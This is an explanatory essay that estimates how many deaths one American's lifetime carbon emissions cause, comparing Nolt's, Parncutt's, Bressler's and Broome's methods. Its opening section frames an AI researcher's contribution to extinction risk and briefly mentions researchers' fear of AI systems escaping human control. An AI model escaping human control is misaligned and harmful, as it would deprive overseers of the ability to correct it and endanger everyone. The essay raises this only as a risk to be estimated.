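# How many deaths does one person's contribution cause? Lifetime carbon emissions and a single AI researcher

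## The question and the arithmetic behind it

Burning fossil fuels emits carbon dioxide, which warms the climate and causes some people to die earlier than they otherwise would. Almost everyone contributes to these emissions, and several philosophers and scientists have tried to estimate how many deaths one person's share causes. Their estimates for an average American range from a fraction of a death to two people killed or seriously harmed. People who build advanced artificial intelligence face the same kind of question, because some of them think the systems they are building could kill a very large number of people, possibly everyone.

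The first of the two people compared here is an average American, who drives to work, heats a house and flies now and then. Bressler (2021), in *The mortality cost of carbon*, multiplied US emissions per person by US life expectancy and got 1,276 tonnes of CO2 over a lifetime, or about 16 tonnes a year. Anton Eriksson, reporting on a discussion of such estimates among climate researchers, notes that some Americans have huge footprints and others small ones, which a national average hides.

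The other person is a researcher at a company building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Her work helps make the next system more powerful than the last. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at one such company, Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. He publicly agreed with Coxon and, according to Fortune (2026), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

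Neither the emitter nor the researcher intends anyone's death, and neither could cause the feared outcome alone. Each adds a small part to a process that thousands or billions of other people also contribute to. The question is how many deaths that small part adds, regardless of blame. In *Climate harms*, Cullity (2019) separates the expected harm of an action from the agent's degree of responsibility for it and from what the agent would give up by acting otherwise. Only the expected harm is at issue here.

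### How the deaths would come about

The causal chain from carbon dioxide emissions to deaths has few steps. *The global temperature-related mortality impact of earlier decarbonization*, a modelling study of Australia, models how emissions affect the concentration of CO2 in the air, how that concentration affects average surface temperature, and how temperature affects the death rate. The last step isolates the effect of one contributor, either the Australian healthcare system or the whole Australian economy.

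Warming kills most directly through heat. It also spreads infectious disease, damages food supplies, worsens floods and may help to start wars. Bressler's count omits deaths from all of these because he found too few usable projections, but they may well outnumber the deaths from heat. Cullity cites figures derived from World Health Organization work in which 90% of climate deaths and other serious effects come from gradual environmental degradation, through malnutrition and disease, and the rest from weather disasters.

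The chain of causes that could lead to an AI catastrophe is not as well measured as the one for carbon emissions. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted a post in which Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research team at Anthropic, described the feared result as "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Researchers mostly worry about AI systems escaping human control, though people could also use AI to kill on a very large scale. The broader term "existential catastrophe" covers both extinction and any equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The latter might leave most people alive, so an estimate of deaths needs both the probability of catastrophe and the fraction of humanity that would die in it.

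Many people reject the premise. The computer scientist Cal Newport calls superintelligence a fairy tale and attributes the harms he does see to reckless experiments by companies pursuing it. Someone who agrees with him will enter a near-zero probability of extinction and get a near-zero estimate of the harm from it. Newport and Hubinger disagree about that probability, but the arithmetic is the same for both.

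### Excess deaths and expected harm

Everyone dies eventually, so "causing a death" has to mean bringing one forward. An excess death is one that happens earlier than it would have without the cause in question. Bressler applies this idea to emissions, counting deaths that happen earlier than they would have if nobody had emitted the additional tonne.

The definition ignores how much life each person loses. A heatwave that kills a dying man two weeks early adds one excess death, and so does a flood that drowns a child. In *How much harm does each of us do?*, Broome (2021) avoids this problem by counting years of life lost. The choice affects the comparison with AI because an extinction would kill people of every age. If heat mostly kills people who are already old or frail, counting deaths makes the harms from emissions and AI look more alike than counting years would.

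Deaths are still the more convenient unit. Readers know what a death is, whereas economic measures of harm tend to mask its moral significance. *Quantifying Global Greenhouse Gas Emissions in Human Deaths to Guide Energy Policy* makes this argument for climate policy in general. Counting deaths also avoids having to put a price on a human life or choose a discount rate for future harm, which is why Bressler reports a death count.

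Since nobody can say which deaths, if any, one person's contribution will bring forward, the estimates deal in expected harm. This is the sum, over the possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its harm:

expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃ + …

Cullity gives the example of a man who dumps toxic waste near a town, knowing that it will probably never reach the water supply but will harm many people if it does. Suppose the chance of contamination is one in 1,000 and contamination would kill 50 people. The expected harm is then 50/1,000, or 0.05 of a death. A thousand separate dumpings of this kind would kill about 50 people on average, though most of the dumpings would kill nobody.

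*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, applies the same arithmetic on a larger scale. It considers AI systems that raise by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza. In that scenario, the annual probability of an epidemic from a lone terrorist's attack might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, which the report equates to roughly 10,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing 10,000 by the added half a percentage point implies an average toll of about two million deaths per epidemic. The 10,000 figure is an average over many years, more than 99% of which would have no such epidemic.

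With extinction, the gap between the expected figure and any real outcome is even wider. If extinction would kill all of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive, raising its probability by one in 8.2 billion adds one expected death, and raising it by one in a billion adds 8.2. But the actual outcome would be either about 8.2 billion deaths or none. An emitter and an AI researcher could therefore cause the same expected harm with very different spreads of possible outcomes. People disagree about whether that difference should matter, and expected harm leaves it out by design.

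### Average share and marginal effect

There are two ways to get from a collective harm to one person's part in it. Let N be the number of contributors and H(N) the expected deaths when all of them contribute. If their contributions are equal, the average-share estimate divides the total by the number of people:

average share = H(N) / N

The marginal estimate compares the world as it is with a world in which one person did not contribute and everyone else did:

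marginal effect = H(N) − H(N − 1)

If a hundred people contribute equally to a process that causes 1,000 deaths, the average share is 10 deaths each, however the process works. One person's marginal effect is the difference between 1,000 and the number of deaths that 99 contributors would cause, and that number depends on how harm grows as people join.

| How harm grows with contributors | Deaths with 100 | Deaths with 99 | Average share | Marginal effect |
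|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to their number | 1,000 | 990 | 10 | 10 |
| With the square of their number | 1,000 | 980.1 | 10 | 19.9 |
| With the square root of their number | 1,000 | 995.0 | 10 | 5.0 |

If harm grows with the square of the number of contributors, one person who stays home saves about 20 lives, twice the average share. If it grows with the square root, she saves about 5, half the average share. The table follows from a general rule. When there are many contributors and harm grows as the k-th power of their number, the marginal effect is close to k times the average share, so the two estimates agree only when k is 1.

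Marginal effects also need not add up to the total. In the squared case, a hundred marginal effects of 19.9 add up to 1,990 deaths, although only 1,000 people die. These figures are consistent because each 19.9 assumes that the other 99 people carry on, which is false if more than one person stops. If all hundred stop together, they save 1,000 lives, or 10 each, which is the average share. The average share therefore suits questions about what a whole group does per head, while the marginal effect suits questions about one person's choice with everyone else's held fixed.

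Both figures recur below, and confusing them is the commonest error in sums of this kind. It is an easy one to make. Cullity, for instance, reasons that his emissions are no more likely than anyone else's to trigger a harmful process. He therefore sets his expected harm, E, equal to the total harm from global emissions during his lifetime, H, multiplied by his proportion of those emissions, P:

E = H × P

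This is an average share, and Cullity offers it as an estimate of the difference his emissions make. Suppose the hundred contributors in the squared case join one at a time. The first adds 0.1 of a death, the second 0.3, the third 0.5, and so on up to 19.9 for the last. Someone who joins at a random point can expect to add 10, which is the average share. But a person deciding whether to take part while the other 99 carry on would be the hundredth contributor, so she would add 19.9. The same reasoning applies to each of the others.

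Cullity's formula therefore gives the marginal effect only if harm rises roughly in a straight line. He has doubts about this, citing the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for the view that the second degree of warming will probably hurt people more than the first, and he calls his result a lower bound. Bressler makes the same point mathematically. The effect of one more tonne depends on the slope of the curve relating temperature to deaths, and on his projections that curve gets steeper as the world warms. This gives some reason to expect that, for emissions, the marginal effect exceeds the average share.

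The shape of the curve for AI is close to guesswork. One more researcher might matter less than the average because the field is crowded and someone else would have done the same work. She might matter more if she has a rare skill, or if harm comes in jumps, so that most contributions change nothing and one changes a great deal. The average share is also harder to define for AI. A person's emissions can be divided by the world's because both are measured in tonnes, but contributions to frontier AI have no common unit. Measuring a researcher's share by headcount, payroll or important ideas would give three different answers.

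A person can also cause an outcome without having a marginal effect on it. In Cullity's example, two people each throw a brick at a window, one a moment after the other. The first brick smashes the window, but its thrower makes no difference to whether the window ends up smashed, because the second brick would have smashed it. A researcher whose employer would have replaced her the next day may be in a similar position, so a marginal estimate of zero would not settle whether she had caused anything.

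### Whose deaths count, and what the count omits

The count for AI includes only people now alive. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts that number at 8.2 billion in July 2026. Some philosophers think the worst thing about extinction would be the loss of all future generations. Including them would multiply the stakes by a vast and disputed number, and the answer would then depend more on that number than on anything about the researcher.

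This is fair to the climate side, even though most of its victims belong to the future, because those people will live and then die early from warming. Bressler counts such deaths up to 2100, and Cullity adds up harm over 1,000 years. After an extinction there would be no later people to die early, and a person who never exists is not an excess death. Bressler's mortality figure also leaves out such missing lives, though his separate estimate of climate damage in dollars includes them. The count is still imprecise about people born between now and a catastrophe. The Census Bureau projects a population of 9 billion by 2039, so using today's figure for a catastrophe in that year would change the total by about a tenth, which is small compared with the disagreement over the probability.

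Estimates of one person's harm also count the deaths caused without subtracting any benefits. Emissions come from activities that keep people employed, warm and fed. Kawall (2011), in *Future Harms and Current Offspring*, argues that a typical American who tried to live on almost no emissions could lose her job and her healthcare, and might suffer as much as the future person she hoped to spare. An AI researcher's work may likewise help to produce medicines that save lives. Anyone deciding what to do would want to consider these benefits, but they do not change the number of deaths caused.

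## Nolt's estimate: one or two people harmed per American

The highest of the climate estimates comes from the philosopher John Nolt's *How Harmful Are the Average American's Greenhouse Gas Emissions?* (2011), which estimates that one American's emissions kill or seriously harm two people. Nolt was answering a claim that people often make without evidence, that one person's part in a fossil-fuelled economy does negligible harm. James Garvey, for example, compared his own four tonnes of CO2 a year with the world's 28.4 billion tonnes and called his harm "impossibly teeny". Avram Hiller quotes this passage in *A “Famine, Affluence, and Morality” for Climate Change?* and sides with Nolt. A very small fraction of a very large harm can still be a large harm, so estimating one person's harm requires multiplying the fraction by the total.

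### The two inputs

The calculation is a single multiplication:

people harmed per American = one American's share of emissions × people harmed by all emissions

Eriksson explains that Nolt began estimating the average American's share of emissions by dividing total US emissions by the US population. In *Quantifying Global Greenhouse Gas Emissions in Human Deaths to Guide Energy Policy*, Joshua Pearce and Richard Parncutt give his lifetime figure as 1,840 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, a unit that converts methane and other greenhouse gases into the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect. Including those gases is one reason the figure is higher than Bressler's 1,276 tonnes, which covers only CO2.

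Nolt compared this lifetime total with all the greenhouse gas that will have contributed to human-caused climate change by 2040. Kawall reports the share as about one two-billionth for an American born in 1960, who would turn 80 that year. That implies total emissions of about 3.7 trillion tonnes (1,840 tonnes times two billion).

The number of victims is much less certain. Nolt estimates that two billion people will suffer or die over the next thousand years. A long horizon makes sense because CO2 stays in the air for two to 20 centuries, according to *The Human Cost of Anthropogenic Global Warming* (Parncutt, 2019). Nolt's figure averages two million victims a year. That is eight times the World Health Organization projection, quoted by Parncutt, of about 250,000 additional deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from malnutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat stress. But Nolt's figure includes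 people who suffer without dying, and it covers centuries in which the world may be much hotter. It is best read as an informed assumption. Nolt called the whole estimate crude, and the researchers in Eriksson's discussion group agreed.

One two-billionth of two billion is one person. To reach two people, the top of Nolt's range, the same share needs four billion victims. Halving or doubling either input halves or doubles the result:

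| One American's share | 1 billion victims | 2 billion victims | 4 billion victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| One four-billionth | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| One two-billionth | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| One billionth | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The share is unlikely to be wrong by much more than a factor of two, because it depends on emissions records and a projection to 2040, but the number of victims could easily be wrong by much more than that.

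None of the entries in the table is a number of deaths. Nolt's estimate is "the suffering and/or deaths of one or two future people", and he does not say how many of the victims die. If one in ten died early, the average American would cause 0.1 to 0.2 excess deaths, and if half did, 0.5 to 1. One or two deaths is therefore the maximum, which would require every victim to die early. Kawall adds that the suffering also varies in severity.

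### Kawall's diluted poison

PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists eight commentaries in the same issue of the journal *Ethics, Policy and Environment*. In one of them, *Responsibility for Emissions* (2011), Lauren Hartzell called Nolt's arithmetic helpful, if rough. Thomas Seager, Evan Selinger and Susan Spierre accepted his calculations and wrote about moral responsibility instead. Kawall objected to the last step, in which one two-billionth of the responsibility for two billion harms becomes responsibility for one whole harm.

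Kawall imagines an evil genius who offers a choice between giving one person a lethal dose of poison and dividing that dose among two billion people, each of whom would get far too little to notice. He argues that, by Nolt's reasoning, the two options should be equally bad because the total dose is the same. Yet the first option kills someone, while the second may harm nobody. Kawall thinks an American's emissions are more like the diluted poison.

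Kawall is right about the poison, because its harm is not proportional to the dose. But Nolt starts from two billion people who are harmed, and Kawall's story leaves them out. To match Nolt's case, the analogy would need two billion poisoners, each dividing a lethal dose among the same two billion people. Every victim would then swallow a full lethal dose and die, so there would be one death per poisoner. Kawall accepts part of this, saying that our emissions cause harm in conjunction with other people's and conceding in a note that the analogy is imperfect, partly because billions of others are also emitting.

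In the expanded story, the difference one poisoner makes still depends on how much poison it takes to kill. If slightly less than a full dose is enough, stopping one poisoner saves nobody, but if only a full dose kills, it saves all two billion people. The marginal effect is therefore either zero or two billion deaths, although the average share is one death in both cases.

Climate change probably does not work like either of these, because heat, hunger and floods kill some people and not others. One person's emissions are easier to picture as a small added risk to many people than as a small dose given to each. Suppose those emissions give each of two billion people an extra one-in-two-billion chance of dying early. The expected number of deaths is then one. If the risks are independent, there is a 37% chance that nobody dies, a 37% chance that exactly one person does, and a 26% chance that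 two or more do.

Hiller argues similarly about a smaller harm. He accepts that ruining one life may be worse than ruining 100,000 people's afternoons, but says the smaller harm can equally be described as a 1 in 100,000 chance of ruining a life.

Kawall's objection therefore lowers the expected harm only if there is separate reason to think that one person's emissions do not change anyone's risk. Someone might still think it worse to poison one person than to raise the risk to two billion people very slightly, but this judgement about how bad the acts are does not change the expected number of deaths.

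Robin Attfield, another of the commentators, pointed out that people can only be harmed if they could have been unharmed. This matters over a thousand years because large changes in energy use alter who meets whom and when they have children. Many of the people alive in 2500 would never have existed if the world had cut its emissions earlier, so they could not have lived longer lives in that world. A count of excess deaths can avoid this problem by comparing how many people die early in each possible future, whoever they are. The AI count does not face the problem because it includes only people now alive.

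### Whose emissions are they?

Nolt's estimate describes a typical American reasonably well, but it is little help in judging the harm any particular American does. Ronald Sandler titled his commentary *Beware of Averages*, and one reason for caution is that footprints are uneven, a point Eriksson's group raised. On Nolt's lower assumption, someone who emits a quarter of the average harms a quarter of a person, and someone who emits five times the average harms five people.

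The harm a person can still avoid also depends on her age. Kawall considers Nolt's American, born in 1960, who decides in 2010 to stop emitting almost entirely. On Nolt's model, she is already responsible for more than half of a harm, or about 0.6 if she emits evenly over 80 years. Changing how she lives can affect only the remaining 0.4.

She could not avoid all of that 0.4 by changing her own habits either. Pearce and Parncutt describe the 1,840 tonnes as the result of personal choices together with "participation in regular social structures". Nolt divides the national total by the population, so each person's share includes emissions from hospitals, road-building and the armed forces. If one person sells her car and stops flying, the armed forces burn as much fuel as before. Hiller notes that this is one reason most writers on climate ethics hold nations and international bodies responsible.

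National totals can also miss emissions a person is responsible for. Jay Odenbaugh's commentary says Nolt's calculation ignores the "porousness" of nations. Because goods cross borders, a count of U.S. emissions may leave out those from the foreign factory that made an American's television and include those from the American farm that fed someone abroad.

The harm attributed to one person depends heavily on whether their descendants' emissions are included. Kawall suggests that a couple worried about their emissions might have one child fewer than they had planned. Assuming one descendant per generation for a thousand years, this would prevent the existence of 40 future people and all their emissions. That may be a reasonable estimate of the difference one decision makes, but it cannot be added to Nolt's figures, because each of those 40 people would have a share of their own. If the same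 tonnes are counted for both parents and descendants, the shares add up to more than the total harm.

### The 1,000-ton rule

Parncutt, of the University of Graz's Centre for Systematic Musicology, estimated deaths alone. He assumed that burning a trillion tonnes of fossil carbon would warm the world by about 2°C, and that this warming would cause about a billion premature deaths over one to two centuries. That works out to one death for every 1,000 tonnes of carbon.

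Temperature rises roughly in proportion to the total carbon burned, by between 1 and 2°C per trillion tonnes. Parncutt used the top of that range. At 1.5°C per trillion tonnes, reaching 2°C would take a third more carbon, and each death would correspond to about 1,330 tonnes.

His billion deaths are mostly a matter of judgement. About ten million people a year already die from causes connected with poverty, such as hunger and curable disease. Parncutt thought it reasonable to assume that warming would double this number for a century:

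10 million extra deaths a year × 100 years = 1 billion deaths

An increase of 50% lasting two centuries gives the same total, as does an extra million deaths a year for a thousand years.

Nolt's likely best case was an increase of 30% for a century, or 300 million deaths. His likely worst case was three billion. He supported the worst case with a list of disasters, such as mass hunger in Africa, the loss of meltwater from glaciers and wars over resources, and supposed that some of these could each kill ten million people a year for a century. He gave a two-in-three chance that the true number lies between 300 million and three billion, and a 95% chance that it lies between 100 million and ten billion. He called this distribution "no more than an educated guess".

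Applying the rule to an American requires a conversion, because Parncutt counts carbon and most emissions figures count CO2. Each carbon atom that burns picks up two oxygen atoms, so 1,000 tonnes of carbon becomes about 3,660 tonnes of CO2. Lifetime emissions of 1,270 tonnes of CO2 then cause:

1,270 / 3,660 ≈ 0.35 deaths

Parncutt's range of 300 to 3,000 tonnes of carbon per death gives 0.12 to 1.2 deaths per American. Pearce's range is wider. In *Climate-changing human activity could lead to 1 billion deaths* (2023), a press release from his university, he says that 1,000 tons probably kill between a tenth of a person and ten people, which gives 0.035 to 3.5 deaths per American.

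The rule can also be stated in years of life lost. Parncutt guesses that the average victim will lose 30 to 40 years, since most will be very young or very old. At 35 years per victim, a tonne of carbon takes about 13 days from somebody's life, and an American's lifetime emissions take about 12 years.

The figure of 0.35 probably underestimates the expected harm, even if Parncutt's odds are right. His estimate of a billion deaths is a median, so the true number is as likely to be above it as below. But a toll of three billion would raise the average much more than a toll of 300 million would lower it. For a distribution shaped like his, the mean is about 1.9 times the median, or about 1.6 times if deaths cannot exceed ten billion. This raises the expected harm to between 0.55 and 0.67 of a death per American. Because the odds are so rough, the exact multiplier matters less than the fact that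 it increases the estimate.

### Support from other estimates

Pearce and Parncutt returned to the rule in 2023 and argued that other work supported it. Under the rule, Nolt's 1,840 tonnes would cause half a death, which they considered roughly consistent with his estimate that one or two people would die or suffer. They also cited Bressler's separate model, which gives 0.29 deaths per American according to State of the Planet, a Columbia University news site.

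They describe Nolt's and Bressler's studies as independent, but Parncutt had cited Nolt's result in 2019 while arguing that a toll of about a billion was plausible. Nolt and Parncutt also divide by nearly the same total emissions. Parncutt's trillion tonnes of carbon makes about 3.7 trillion tonnes of CO2, which matches the total implied by the share Nolt assigns to one American. Their answers differ almost entirely because Nolt counts two to four billion people dead or suffering, while Parncutt counts one billion dead. If half of Nolt's two billion died, the two estimates would be about the same.

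The similarity to Bressler's figure is also hard to interpret. He counts only deaths from heat, while the rule is supposed to include every cause of death. If both estimates covered the same period and the same amount of warming, their similarity would imply that hunger, disease and war add few deaths.

Pearce and Parncutt also draw a comparison with research on the range of temperatures in which people have usually lived. At 2°C of warming, about two billion people would be outside that range. They reach a billion deaths by assuming that warming eventually kills half of those people, but nothing in the comparison shows that half is the right fraction.

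### What dividing a total assumes

Both methods divide total harm by total emissions, so they assign as many deaths to a tonne emitted in 1900 as to one emitted in 2030. This understates the effect of an additional tonne if each degree of warming does more harm than the last, as Cullity and Bressler expect.

In Pearce and Parncutt's own numbers, this could make a twofold difference. A billion deaths from 2°C of warming is an average of 50 million per tenth of a degree, but for additional warming they estimate 100 million deaths per tenth of a degree. At that rate, and with 2°C of warming per trillion tonnes, one death corresponds to 500 tonnes of carbon, and an American's emissions cause about 0.7 of a death. A factor of two is well within the margin of error they claim, but it is also exactly the gap between the average and marginal estimates when harm grows with the square of the total.

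Hiller defends using the average harm per tonne to estimate the marginal effect. He admits that harm does not rise in exact proportion to emissions and may jump at certain thresholds. Since nobody knows where the thresholds are, he argues, the expected harm from an extra tonne should still be close to the average. He makes an exception for a catastrophe that will happen whatever any one person does, because the marginal effect would then be small.

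His argument works better for sudden jumps in harm than for harm that steepens gradually. Uncertainty about where a threshold lies spreads its expected harm over many tonnes. But if each tonne does more harm than the one before, the last tonne does more harm than the average one, and that uncertainty does not remove the difference. Measuring the difference requires modelling two futures that differ only by a small amount of emissions and comparing the deaths in each, which Nolt and Parncutt did not attempt.

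## Bressler and Broome: modelling the effect of additional emissions

In 2021 R. Daniel Bressler, then at Columbia University, published a model that makes this comparison. He added a small pulse of CO2 to the world's 2020 emissions and worked out how many more people would die early by 2100. The result is a marginal estimate of extra deaths per tonne, which he called the mortality cost of carbon.

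### How the model works

Bressler started from DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate. In DICE, economic activity produces emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming reduces economic output. Economists use such models to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the harm in dollars from emitting one more tonne of CO2. Deaths made up less than 5% of the damage in DICE, so Bressler added a population whose death rate depends on temperature.

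The link between the two is a curve that gives the rise in the global death rate at each level of warming:

δ(T) = β₁T + β₂T²

Here T is how many degrees warmer the world is than before industrialisation, δ is the proportional rise in the death rate, and β₁ and β₂ are constants that Bressler fitted to existing projections. At 4.1°C the death rate rises by 3.8%. By the end of the century about 120 million people a year would die anyway, so this comes to 4.6 million excess deaths a year.

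To fit the curve, Bressler surveyed 100 studies and chose three, each of which had gaps. A World Health Organization study projected deaths from heat but left out the lives that milder winters would save. A study in *Lancet Planetary Health* covered regions with about 40% of the world's population and did not account for people adapting to heat. The third, from a group of climate scientists and economists called the Climate Impact Lab, did account for adaptation. Bressler weighted the three equally. His final result does not depend heavily on either of the first two studies, rising by 5% without the WHO study and by 20% without the *Lancet* study.

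The mortality cost of carbon multiplies three quantities for each year and adds up the years from 2020 to 2100:

deaths per tonne = sum of (rise in death rate per extra degree) × (extra degrees per tonne) × (deaths expected anyway)

The slope of the curve, which is the rise in the death rate per extra degree, changes a great deal over the century. Until warming reaches 2°C, excess deaths stay at around 100,000 a year. They then climb faster and faster, passing four million a year at 4°C. A million tonnes of CO2 emitted in 2020 therefore cause five deaths between 2046 and 2050, but 40 between 2096 and 2100, and 226 over the whole period.

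### The result for one American

In Bressler's baseline scenario, global emissions keep growing for most of the century and the world warms by 4.1°C by 2100. One more tonne then causes 0.000226 of a death, or 2.26 deaths for every 10,000 tonnes. It takes 4,434 tonnes to cause one expected death, which is as much as 3.5 average Americans or 146 average Nigerians emit in their lifetimes. For one American:

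1,270 tonnes × 0.000226 ≈ 0.29 deaths

The average person in the world emits 347 tonnes over a lifetime, which causes 0.08 of a death. An average Indian's emissions cause 0.03.

These figures treat a lifetime's emissions as if they were all released in 2020. As State of the Planet points out, they do not mean that each living American is on course to cause 0.29 deaths. An American born in 1960 had emitted most of her total before 2020, while one born in 2020 will emit nearly all of hers later, when the world is warmer but fewer years remain in the period over which deaths are counted.

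Bressler also modelled a world that follows the best policy according to his version of DICE. Emissions fall almost to zero by 2050, and warming reaches 2.4°C by 2100. The mortality cost drops by 53%, to 1.07 deaths per 10,000 tonnes, and one American's emissions cause about 0.14 deaths. Total temperature-related deaths by 2100 fall much further, from 83 million to nine million. According to the news organisation ProPublica, experts consider both scenarios possible but expect emissions to end up between them.

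The central estimates hide a wide range. Multiplying Bressler's low and high values by 1,270 tonnes gives these figures for one American:

| Scenario | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (4.1°C by 2100) | −0.22 | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| Best policy (2.4°C by 2100) | −0.27 | 0.14 | 0.66 |

A negative figure means that the emissions save lives on balance. Warming makes extreme heat more common and extreme cold rarer, and in the low estimates it prevents more deaths from cold than it causes from heat. The low figure is further below zero in the cooler scenario because there is less extreme heat to offset the milder winters.

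The low value is below the 10th percentile and the high value is above the 90th, but they are not a formal confidence interval, because the WHO study gave its highest and lowest estimates without probabilities. The range covers only uncertainty about how temperature affects death rates, not uncertainty about how much the world will emit or how much it will warm as a result.

The negative figures do not indicate a real chance that emissions save lives overall, because the count includes the main way in which warming prevents deaths but leaves out deaths from floods, crop failures, infectious disease and war. It also stops in 2100, just when each extra fraction of a degree does the most damage in the baseline scenario.

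### Why the 2021 figure may be too high

These omissions all suggest that the true number of deaths is higher. But a rough check on the model suggests that 0.29 may be too high for the deaths it does count.

In the baseline scenario, a million extra tonnes of CO2 cause 40 deaths in the last five years of the century, or eight a year. On a quadratic curve fitted to the death tolls Bressler reports at 2°C and 4.1°C, each further degree of warming at that point adds three or four million deaths a year. A million tonnes would therefore have to warm the world by at least two millionths of a degree to cause eight deaths a year. Parncutt's 1,000-ton rule relies on a warming of 1 to 2°C per trillion tonnes of carbon, or only 0.3 to 0.5 millionths of a degree per million tonnes of CO2. That much warming would cause about two deaths a year at most.

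Bressler expected readers to find his result surprisingly large compared with the total death toll, and attributed its size to the steepness of the curve. The check above already uses the steepest part, so steepness cannot explain the gap. He also notes that other researchers have found faults in DICE's climate module, which may produce too much warming per tonne. The published figures do not show where the gap comes from, but they give a reason to prefer his later work, which uses a different climate model.

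### The 2025 revision

Bressler had already revised his estimate once before publication. His working paper of August 2020 put the mortality cost at 2.35 deaths per 10,000 tonnes, or one death for every 3.3 Americans. *Breaking Down the Mortality and Social Cost of Carbon* (Bressler, January 2025) made a larger revision, replacing DICE with a newer model that covers 184 countries separately and follows deaths to 2300. Bressler ran the model 10,000 times with different assumptions about emissions, population, economic growth and the climate. The typical emissions path in these runs is moderate, well below the 2021 baseline.

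The new model produces two results, depending on whether people cope better with heat as they get richer. Higher incomes let people buy air conditioning, work fewer hours outdoors at the hottest times of day and live in cooler parts of a city.

| Assumption about rising incomes | Deaths per 10,000 tonnes | Tonnes per death | Deaths per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| They reduce vulnerability to heat | 1.37 | 7,309 | 0.17 |
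| They make no difference | 3.93 | 2,542 | 0.50 |

Bressler argues that ignoring rising incomes overstates deaths if richer people protect themselves better. The lower figure is therefore closer to a central estimate, although it depends on poor countries growing richer over the next few centuries.

The higher figure exceeds the 0.29 of 2021 mostly because it counts deaths for two centuries longer. With rising incomes, half of the deaths happen within 100 years of the emissions, so the toll by 2100 is less than 0.09 of a death per American. Without rising incomes, 10 million tonnes cause more deaths each year until a peak of 17 in 2166. Even at 17 deaths in every year until 2100, the toll would be about 0.16 of a death per American. Both versions of the new model therefore give a figure below 0.29 for the period that Bressler's first paper covered, partly because the emissions path is milder.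 The lower figures weaken the support that the 0.29 gave to the 1,000-ton rule.

Low-income and lower-middle-income countries account for 83% of the deaths from additional emissions, and South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa together account for 75%. Europe and the western hemisphere each account for 2%. In some rich, cold countries, additional emissions save lives on balance, but the emissions needed to save one life across those countries, about 713,000 tonnes, cause 99 deaths in the others.

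Most of the deaths are in poor countries, so the dollar cost of a tonne depends heavily on how economists value those deaths. Under the approach that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted in 2023, a death counts for less in a country with lower incomes, and Bressler puts the social cost of carbon at $237 a tonne. Weighting losses by how much a dollar matters to the person who loses it raises the cost to $3,567, though the number of deaths is the same. Bressler and Heal (2026) discuss how to value these deaths in a book chapter.

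The new model still counts only deaths from heat and cold, and it measures heat by air temperature alone. Humidity matters because people cool themselves by sweating, and sweat evaporates slowly in humid air. Bressler left it out because the available climate models give no estimate of how an extra tonne affects humid heat, and few studies have measured how humid heat affects death rates.

### From one tonne to a national policy

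Governments and journalists can apply the same figure to much larger amounts of CO2. Bressler estimated that the emissions cuts from the Inflation Reduction Act, the main US climate law of 2022, would save 2.8 million lives by 2300, or 8.6 million if rising incomes do not reduce vulnerability to heat. Congress cut many of the law's tax credits for clean energy in July 2025, so it may save fewer lives than estimated.

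In November 2025 ProPublica and the Guardian used the metric to estimate the effect of the Trump administration's climate policies. The research firm Rhodium Group had forecast that the policies would add 5.7 billion tonnes of emissions by 2035. Multiplying this by the 2021 baseline value gave 1.3 million deaths in the 80 years after 2035, and the low-emissions value gave 613,000. With the lower of the two 2025 values, the same emissions would cause about 780,000 deaths by 2300.

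The EPA called Bressler's calculation "an exercise in moral posturing, not rigorous science" and said that it ignored the uncertainty in long-term climate projections. The second criticism seems unfair to his papers, which report a range that includes negative numbers. It applies better to a headline figure of 1.3 million deaths, which depends on one emissions scenario and the centre of a wide range. On the president's orders, the EPA has also stopped considering the social cost of carbon, so the official measure most closely related to Bressler's no longer guides US regulation.

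### Broome's estimate in years of life

Broome, a philosopher and former professor of economics, published his own estimate in a 2021 chapter, the same year as Bressler's first paper. He summarises the result in *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024* (Broome, 2024). An average American's emissions shorten other people's lives by six or seven years in total if the world responds very weakly to climate change, or by about half a year if the response is moderately strong. He calls the estimate very tentative.

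His data came from the Climate Impact Lab, whose study also supplied a third of Bressler's curve. In *Valuing the global mortality consequences of climate change*, Carleton and colleagues (2022) used detailed local records from 40 countries to estimate how temperature affects death rates at different ages. They then projected the results to the rest of the world and into the future, allowing for adaptation. They calculated how many years of life people would lose but published only the dollar value of the loss.

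Broome therefore worked backwards, in principle by dividing the dollar value of the lost life by the value the study places on one year. If a tonne of CO2 did $50 of damage by shortening lives, and a year of life were worth $100,000, the tonne would shorten lives by a total of 0.0005 of a year, or a little over four hours. The real calculation is more complicated, because economists discount future losses and may value a year of life differently from one country to another. In *The focus on emissions* (Broome, 2023), he calls his reverse engineering crude compared with the original work.

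The same essay says that one tonne of CO2 shortens people's lives by about four hours in a scenario Broome considers plausible. At that rate, a typical European who emits 560 tonnes over a lifetime would take about three months of life from other people. An American who emits 1,270 tonnes would take about seven months, close to the half year in Broome's chapter. The six or seven years in the weak-response case imply 40 to 50 hours a tonne.

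The four hours are an average over everyone in the world and over every way the future might turn out. Broome points out that cancelling a trip might prevent a hurricane a century from now, or send one along a more destructive path, and nobody could find out which. Climate, which is weather averaged over many years, is much easier to predict than the weather itself. Simulations can therefore estimate the average effect of a tonne of emissions, even though nobody can know its actual effect.

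### Why other people's emissions matter so much

Broome's American emits the same amount in both cases, but she does about 13 times as much harm in the one where other people have done little to cut their emissions. Her emissions add roughly the same fraction of a degree either way, but that extra warming does more harm in a much hotter world.

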